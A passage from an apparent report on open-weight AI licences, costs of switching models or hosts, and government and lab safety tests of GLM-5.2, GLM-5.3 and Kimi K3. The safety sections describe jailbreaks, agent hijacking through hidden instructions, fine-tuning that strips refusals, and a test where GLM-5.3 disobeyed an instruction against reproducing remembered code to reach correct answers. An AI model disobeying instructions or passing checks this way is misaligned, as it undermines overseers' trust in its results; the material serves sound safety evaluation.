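Comparing prices at a single host removes some of these differences. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* page matches Moonshot's launch price for real-time use, while its *GLM 5.2* page undercuts Z.ai's price by about a third, at 0.93 dollars for input and 3.00 for output. The licences could explain this contrast, but so could customers' willingness to pay for the latest version. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* page lists prices of 1.40 and 4.40, about 50% more than for GLM-5.2, although the two models have the same size and base and should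 cost about the same to run. Willingness to pay explains that increase better than the licence does, because GLM-5.3's security clause applies only to companies far larger than most hosts.

Doubleword also sells K3 at half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for an answer, so any agreement it has with Moonshot evidently does not set a single price.

The K3 licence has therefore not stopped hosts from competing on price, but it may have raised prices overall. Since the agreements are private, outsiders can't tell how much of the 9.60 dollars goes to Moonshot, or whether some of the cheapest hosts pay nothing because they are below the threshold. Researchers could test the licence's effect on prices properly if a developer changed only the licence of a model already on sale.

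The clause also affects how safely a customer can rely on other hosts. When a host only has to download a file, the American government has few ways to stop it. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it unclear whether courts would allow a ban, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which sanctions can prohibit. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to Reuters. If he did, American hosts could have to drop K3 all at once, and their customers would lose much of the independence that open weights were supposed to give them. A customer running its own copy on its own machines would be in a better position, since it needs no agreement for internal use.

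Some customers rent K3 from an American host so that Moonshot never sees their requests. An agreement that gave Moonshot access to those requests would defeat that purpose, but an audit that only counts tokens need not.

### What closed providers put in their terms

Closed providers do not need a model-as-a-service clause, because nobody can host their models without a contract. Their terms mainly cover what customers may do and what the provider may change.

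In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all banned using their services to build competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms also banned using its services to build competing products. OpenAI's business terms exempted models that only sort or classify data, provided the customer kept them in-house.

These bans have a safety purpose, because a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But they apply when the new model competes with the provider's, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, an insurer might have saved two years of Claude's replies to claims letters. Training a small model on those replies might be its cheapest way to leave Anthropic, but it would need a lawyer to find out whether the terms allow it. A narrower ban, limited to general-purpose models or to dangerous subjects, would keep most of the safety benefit and make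 it easier for customers to leave.

Regional limits mostly serve national security. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also excluded companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries. A German manufacturer could lose access to Claude if it were sold to a Chinese buyer. Open weights have no such limit unless the licence adds one, as Meta's did for the EU. Customers who need a model hosted in a particular region may still be unable to find a host there. For example, OpenRouter does not offer K3 through its service that keeps requests within the EU.

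Suspension has the strongest safety case, because it can stop a customer who is writing malware. It also makes honest customers dependent on the provider, which judges whether they have broken the rules, and a business may be offline while it appeals. A right to a prompt review would reduce that risk without protecting attackers much. A commitment to keep serving customers during an investigation would be more dangerous, at least for serious misuse.

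Retiring old models does more to create dependence than to protect anyone. A provider sometimes has a safety reason to withdraw a model, such as a flaw it can't repair, but it also saves money by running fewer versions. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2 is exactly a year after its release. If the firm in the earlier example had to spend 200,000 dollars a year on rewriting and retesting, that would come to almost 16,700 dollars a month, slightly more than its whole monthly bill for Fable 5.2. Moving to the same developer's next model probably costs less, which gives the firm a reason to stay with that developer.

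Price changes have no safety purpose. Customers who pay the list price are guaranteed only a short notice period before a change, although large customers can negotiate a fixed rate.

### What developers can enforce

A licence has legal force only if people need the permission it grants. For ordinary software they do, because copyright protects the code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement.

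Copyright is harder to claim for weights, because American law protects works by human authors and an automated procedure sets the value of each weight. A developer could answer that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training, but that argument is stronger for the code than for a file of 2.8 trillion numbers. Trade secret law protects the weights of closed models against theft, but it no longer helps once the developer has put the file on a public website.

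If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to rely on contract. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 provides for this by treating anyone who uses the model as having accepted the agreement, and it names California's courts for disputes. Moonshot's licence for K3 has no acceptance clause and names no court or governing law. Someone who copied K3 from a friend's hard drive could plausibly argue that they never agreed to the licence.

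Big companies nevertheless behave as though the clause binds them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have excellent lawyers, yet according to Reuters they were negotiating with Moonshot instead of testing its licence in court. They may want early access to the next Kimi model, or think even a small risk of losing a lawsuit isn't worth taking. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that Ollama likewise obtained a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 as a cloud service. So these clauses probably work best on well-known companies that sell to the public, which are the ones a developer wants to charge, and worst on the people whom the misuse clauses concern.

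Open-weight licences are also hard to revoke. Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable. The MIT licence has no clause on revocation, but if a developer tried to withdraw it, users could object that they had relied on it in good faith. Z.ai's new licence therefore applies to GLM-5.3 and leaves GLM-5.2 under MIT. If a user breaks the terms of the Llama licence, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. K3's licence has no termination clause, so Moonshot would have to argue that a user who ignored the conditions never had permission. Neither company can check whether a user has deleted a private copy.

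Breaking these licences has had few known consequences. Meta's rules did not prevent the alleged military use of Llama in China, and a ban on future use would do little to stop an army that already has the weights. Commercial disputes tend to end more quietly. In March 2026 people discovered that Cursor, which makes programming tools, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose licence included the display duty. Willison's *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (2026) quotes Moonshot's response, in which the company congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor had access through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Outsiders could not have learned Cursor's obligations from the public licence. K3's exemption for certified partners has since made such arrangements explicit.

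Contractual bans on distillation are also difficult to enforce against people who never agreed to them. US officials accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to help create K3, while Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. Anthropic can close the accounts of customers who break its terms, and it can sue them if it can identify them and find a court with jurisdiction. It would have a much weaker claim against a hospital that downloaded K3, because the hospital never accepted those terms. Copyright in Fable's answers is little help, because Anthropic's commercial terms give customers whatever rights it has in them. Once a developer has published a distilled model, the original provider is left with technical defences against further attempts and whatever action governments are willing to take.

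## Experiments and surveys on the cost of switching

The earlier price example assumed that a company would spend 60,000 dollars to change models and 6,000 dollars to change hosts. Researchers have measured parts of the real cost, but not the total for a typical company.

### What a customer has to redo

After a year of using a model, a business has prompts and tool definitions (descriptions of the functions a model may call, such as looking up an order) that fit that model. The pass marks in its tests may fit the model too, which is easier to overlook. Pan points out in *The Hidden Switching Costs of LLM Vendor Lock-In* that a team may require 87% accuracy only because its current model achieves about that much. A new model could then fail the tests while doing the job well.

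| What the customer has | After a change of model | After a change of host, with the same open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Retest, and rewrite where needed | Survive |
| Tests | Rerun, and revise any that fit the old model's habits | Survive, but need a rerun |
| Tool definitions | Adapt and retest | Survive if the new host supports the same interface |
| Fine-tuned version | Train again | Survives if the customer has the weights and the new host will run them |
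| Search index of documents | Rebuild if the model that encodes the documents changes too | Survives if that model stays the same |
| Stored conversations and memory | Survive if the old host allows export | Same |
| Cached text | Lost | Lost |
| Staff habits | Relearn | Survive |

Rebuilding the search index can be expensive. Many applications find relevant documents by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and embeddings from different models are not compatible. Pan estimates the computing cost of re-encoding 50 million documents at tens of thousands of dollars. Many companies use a gateway, which is software that lets an application call any developer's model in the same way. Pan estimates that a gateway eliminates only about 20% of the switching cost, but offers no data for the figure.

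### Moving prompts between models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, used an automated search to find the best prompt for each of several models on a programming test. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% of the problems with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own. GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points when given Llama's best prompt. If a customer had upgraded from GPT-4o to the stronger o3 but kept the old prompt, o3 would have solved 92.3% of the problems instead of 98.4%. Several of the researchers work for the consulting company Accenture, and the paper presents a tool for converting prompts.

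Those losses are relative to a prompt tuned for the new model. The results look milder in studies that compare borrowed prompts with the new model's ordinary performance. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of logical inference. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved the results on chess puzzles, 16 made them worse and two changed nothing. An old prompt will therefore often work, but a customer can't tell in advance whether it will, and may lose some quality by not tuning a new one.

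*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* helps explain the mixed results. Plain instructions carried over reliably between models, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed changes. Automatic translation matched expert-written prompts and cut the manual work by 97%. Tools like this could do more than published weights to make changing models easier.

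Agents may also behave differently after a move to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied after being put under pressure, and found rates of 97.1% with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Moving from Gemma to GLM would roughly double the failure rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. An agent could also do its job less well after a move even if it complied just as often.

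### Migrations at real companies

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, chose among eleven candidates when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models because they could not consistently produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which staff fixed by adding examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked surprisingly well. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, neither rewriting by hand nor automatic tools produced a clearly better prompt.

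Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Qwen3-32B was also the only finalist available in every region Verint needed, counting those where Verint could host it itself, so open weights made the choice easier. The tests were small, with 200 public questions and 51 of Verint's own in the final comparison, and Casey and colleagues do not say what the migration cost. They say such migrations happen about every 12 months.

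Switching models seems to get faster with practice. At the software company Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). The company credits a structured process of running a set of tests on the new model, fixing the prompts that fail, and repeating.

Most programmers are less thorough. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The work depended heavily on what the application did:

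| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The last row rests on only 62 cases, and in a smaller, hand-checked sample the three heavier types needed between 224 and 411 lines. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but all three types took far more work than replacing a model behind a simple prompt.

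Lines of code are a poor measure of hours spent testing, but few of these programmers seem to have tested much. Only 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (a set of tests that checks whether old features still work). An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the old model's shutdown date, and applications that already had a gateway migrated hardly any earlier. A business that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face a shutdown date set by a provider.

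In cases where programmers named the new model, only 8% moved to another provider, while 16% added a second and kept the first. This is consistent with lock-in, as are usage records that suggest customers stay with their provider, but customers may also be satisfied or simply accept the replacement their provider recommends.

Customers need to test a new model even when they stay with the same developer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions became reliably harder, with the success rate falling by at least 20 points. A customer whose work resembled those questions would have been worse off after the upgrade.

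Scores for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting errors. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could break.

### The same model from another host

Changing hosts should avoid most of this work, because the weights stay the same. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, in the last three months of 2025, using request logs, published prices and their own tests. The researchers work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service sends customers' requests to different hosts, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

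Prices varied least. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, but some charged much less. Choosing among hosts cut the bill for about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 38%, from 7,355 yuan to 4,577.

Speed varied much more between hosts. Sending DeepSeek-V3.2 requests to well-chosen hosts produced text about 90% faster on average than using DeepSeek's own service. Some hosts were slow to respond less than 0.3% of the time and others almost 5%, although Li and colleagues do not publish their threshold for "slow". Some hosts reported success but returned an error message or nothing, which makes it hard for a customer's software to recover automatically.

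Hosts also differed in context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A law firm with a 150-page contract can't use a host that accepts only 100 pages, however cheap it is.

The request format a customer's software uses can limit the choice of host just as much. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, for a typical model, about 12 accepted requests in OpenAI's format but fewer than four accepted Anthropic's. A customer whose software uses Anthropic's format would have to rewrite part of it to use the other hosts.

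A particular customer could therefore move to fewer hosts than a list shows. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 23 hosts, but some would be too slow, accept too little text or lack the right interface. Li and colleagues also did not establish that the hosts ran identical weights or gave equally good answers. A careful customer still has to run its tests after changing hosts, but if one host fails the tests, the customer can try another before rewriting prompts.

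### What a cold cache costs

A model has to process all the text in a conversation before it can answer. In a long conversation, most of that text was already processed for the previous answer, so hosts store the results in a cache and reuse them. The cache is warm if it already holds the conversation and cold if it does not. Text from a warm cache is far cheaper. DeepSeek's peak price for its Flash model, for example, was 0.04 yuan per million tokens from a warm cache and 2 yuan per million tokens processed from scratch.

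A customer who leaves loses this discount on the first request to the new provider. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the difference by sending identical histories to DeepSeek, the incumbent, with a warm cache, and to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-flash, the rival, with a cold one. They repeated this 20 times at each of three history lengths, putting a new marker in every sentence each time so that the rival could not reuse earlier text.

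Converted from the listed prices at 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the approximate costs per request were:

| Length of history | Incumbent, warm | Rival, cold | Premium for switching | Incumbent, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.011 cents | 0.15 cents | 1,225% | 0.28 cents |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.062 cents | 1.6 cents | 2,412% | 2.8 cents |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.12 cents | 3.1 cents | 2,529% | 5.6 cents |

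At 100,000 tokens, the rival split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens as DeepSeek did and charged 20 times DeepSeek's cached price for each, so the history cost almost 28 times as much. The whole request cost only about 25 times as much because DeepSeek charged full price for the new question and answer. That charge was about half of DeepSeek's bill with the history cached at 10,000 tokens but only about 5% at 200,000, so the premium for switching grows with length.

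Lu and colleagues conclude that the premium is the value of the incumbent's cache, not a penalty at the rival. The last column supports this, since the rival would have been 44% to 47% cheaper if DeepSeek had also had to process the history from scratch. The cache discount also reflects a real saving. On a small model running on a laptop's graphics chip, a warm cache made a request of about 65,000 tokens 237 times cheaper to serve, though the ratio in a data centre could be quite different.

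The sums are small despite the high percentages. A company that moved 10,000 open conversations of 100,000 tokens each would pay about 150 dollars extra. At Fable 5.2's list price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, the same first requests would cost about 8,000 dollars, far less than the 60,000 dollars assumed in the price example for changing models. The company would pay this only once per conversation, since the new provider can then cache the text. The cost matters more for software that switches between models many times during one task.

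Open weights do not remove this cost, because the cache stays with the host. If the customer had moved to another host that charged DeepSeek's prices, the first request at 100,000 tokens would have cost 2.8 cents, more than at the rival. Lu and colleagues suggest that new providers could charge less for older parts of a conversation. A 10% discount for each round of age would cut the cost of moving a ten-round history by 35%, but no provider offers this.

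Delay could bother users more than the price. At 200,000 tokens, the rival took 71 seconds to begin its answer with a cold cache and 41 seconds with a warm one, compared with 1.5 seconds for DeepSeek, so most of the wait came from the rival's slower service. The experiment covers only one pair of providers, and a price test like this can't show whether the rival's answers were as good or whether the premium would have made any customer stay. A Chinese public research fund paid for the work, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

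### What users and executives report

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people to tick every AI chat model they had actively used in the past six months. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and almost 80% of respondents used AI chat daily. All three are independent researchers and report no financial ties to the companies involved.

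The conclusion that switching costs are negligible goes further than the data support. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and tried Claude twice counts as a user of both, without having given up anything. Opening a second chatbot in a browser is also much easier than moving a company's software.

Their other results suggest that some users are attached to the chatbot they already use. Among 69 paying ChatGPT users, 43.5% said they would keep their plan after a 25% price rise, and 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had used another model first. Habit could explain that gap, but so could the fact that people who dislike their first chatbot tend to leave it. Answers about a hypothetical price rise are also a poor guide to what people do when prices actually rise.

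Zapier, whose software connects applications and lets customers swap AI models, surveyed 542 American executives and other decision-makers in early 2026 through the survey firm Centiment. All worked at organisations that pay for AI. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected.

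That comes to about 38% of everyone surveyed. But Zapier published a single figure that combines failed migrations with difficult but successful ones, so a migration that took three weeks instead of one could count the same as one the company abandoned. Zapier also has an interest in the result, since it recommends its own product as the remedy.

IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting, found that 71% of 1,000 senior executives thought switching their primary AI vendor or model would be difficult. It ran the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics across 16 countries between February and April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the optimism in Zapier's survey, because a company can complete a difficult switch within a month. Neither survey separates changing hosts from changing models, so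 they can't show how much open weights would have helped.

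## Safety tests of open-weight models

Safety testers try to find out how much harm someone could do with a model, whereas a business tests whether it can do the work. With an open-weight model, safety testers also have to allow for changes people might make after downloading it.

### Ability, refusals and altered weights

A tester has to establish what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold as the developer shipped them, and whether they still hold after someone alters the weights. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. A model may refuse every request for malware yet be very good at writing it, or agree to every request but be too weak to do serious harm.

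Testers switch off as many safeguards as they can when measuring a model's ability, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. They test the safeguards as shipped by leaving everything on and counting how often the model refuses plain requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal). They need an altered copy of the model to measure what happens after tampering.

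Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. They add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A useful test therefore measures how much work it takes to remove the safeguards and how much of the model's ability is left afterward.

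### GLM-5.2 in American tests

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, downloaded them and ran the model on servers it controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

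The distance from the best closed models depended heavily on the test (all scores are percentages):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
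| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos Preview on science questions but scored about half as high on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it. The gap between the models is wider on long practical tasks, the kind of work a cyberattack involves, than on exam questions.

CAISI ran the closed models in this comparison without their separate filters. The table therefore compares the publicly available GLM-5.2 with versions of the closed models that the public cannot use.

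In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests that CAISI wrote, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated bad intent. A safeguard that reacts mainly to stated intent will stop few attackers except careless ones. It's hard to stop more of them without also hindering defenders, who build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious.

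GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer also counted against the model.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its users. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey the attacker. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also seemed to resist attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. This kind of protection suits open-weight models because honest users have no reason to remove it.

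CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with altered weights. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users who host it themselves can bypass the safeguards however robust they are. Refusal rates therefore matter far less than ability scores when assessing the risk from a hostile user with a private copy. They are still useful to a hospital or hosting provider that intends to run the model as shipped.

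CAISI published these findings on 17 July, a month after the weights came out, which was too late to affect the release.

### SaferAI's harsher result

The non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

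The tests that reported "refused most" and "refused none" used different requests. CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious questions but helps with technical work that could be useful to an attacker. SaferAI's hacking tasks were probably closer to this technical work.

Opus 4.7's refusals are good evidence that its safeguards work. But similar refusals from closed models hindered Hugging Face during the break-in by OpenAI's models, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the argument that open-weight models help defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

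Some closed models also lack strong safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both companies can patch them.

### Kimi K3 and the score of zero

American and British testers reached Kimi K3 before its weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the file. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

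Its best-known result comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to turn the flaw into an attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24%, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws. The most capable closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

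K3's score of zero out of 41 shows that it was far behind, but not that it could never succeed. If the model had a 5% chance on each flaw, it would fail all 41 about one time in eight. An attacker who made 50 attempts with the same odds would have a 92% chance of at least one success. This calculation treats every flaw as equally hard, so it overstates the attacker's chances if some are beyond the model. A skilled person could also finish an attack that K3 had partly completed.

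The same assessment included a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

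Supporters of release have tended to cite the zero result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site that ends by supporting further open releases, cites it as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat" and leaves out the network attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports mixed results. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long, multi-stage attacks but produced no verified solution on a harder set of tasks.

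Both governments call their assessment preliminary. K3's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

K3's zero was reassuring for only a few weeks. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai achieved the gain entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the base model or architecture.

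CAISI's July tests measured GLM-5.2 as it stood, not how much better at hacking it could become with further training. Few others could have matched Z.ai's work, which needed so many simulated tasks that the company had to use AI agents to build some of them. But GLM-5.2's weights are public under the MIT licence, so a government or a large company could try something similar.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six in that many attempts could easily be due to chance. On a private Anthropic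 test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and GLM-5.2 on none.

A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A person still had to choose the target and supply the information, but the price would deter very few people.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the published model's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated cases but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team then altered the weights, the test CAISI had not run on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 as shipped had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. The altered copy refused only 6% of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and Kumari reports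 that it could still do most of its normal work. A developer could truthfully advertise the shipped model's refusal rate, but that rate would be almost no guide to how the copy a criminal would use behaves.

Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models is another reason for caution about its results, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company is considering a stock market listing. Anthropic also chose the tests, one of which nobody else can run. The comparison with Claude's safeguards calls for the most caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product with techniques it had picked.

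The claims about GLM-5.3 itself are easier to trust, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the tests. Organizations with no model to sell had already begun doing so. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues also concede that the model's abilities can help defenders, which does not help Anthropic's sales.

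Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added several protections, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai also gave the model to selected security partners before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The screening and monitoring are real safeguards on Z.ai's own service, but a private copy has only the trained refusals, and Anthropic's altered version shows that these do little to stop a determined user.

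### When a model remembers the answers

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one and spot the change. This doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original, which are the kind real attackers look for, so the score may overstate the danger. Irregular has seen closed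 models do the same, so the problem affects both sides of a comparison between open and closed models. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve it.

Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly reproduced it and reached correct answers that way. This is a concern for a business that gives the model access to its systems, even one with no interest in hacking, because a test that checks only final answers would not detect that the model had disobeyed an instruction.

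### Training a model towards harm before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has a good reason to find out before release what a hostile user could turn its model into. In worst-case testing, the developer picks a kind of harm, fine-tunes a private copy of the model to be as capable of causing it as possible, and compares the result with models people can already get. If the developer's best effort is only slightly more capable than those models, an outsider with less money and skill probably won't do much better.

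Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and decided that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

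Zhang states the conclusion more strongly than Özcan and colleagues, writing that OpenAI found the release could add new biological capabilities. Both accounts can be right if the addition was small.

Matching o3 is not reassuring by itself, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts. The case for releasing gpt-oss depended on DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download and which scored about the same. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps moving and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

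A worst-case test also covers only the attacks the developer thought of. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate the training that produced GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability surprised even Z.ai. Even so, a developer learns much more by tampering with its own model before release than by only counting refusals.

Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker they have in mind before testing, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. A novice working alone for a weekend and a state laboratory with two years require different tests. A developer that hasn't chosen between them can get a reassuring result for one and report it as though it covered both.

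### Protections built into the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out. A developer can filter the training data, for instance by deleting papers on how viruses become more transmissible. Someone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to teach it, which takes suitable material and some expertise.

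In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove information about biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about these threats, and did so much better than models given protections after training. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

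Filtering has several known weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, such as a document from a search tool. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found filtering did little for gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on the details of how developers filter. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

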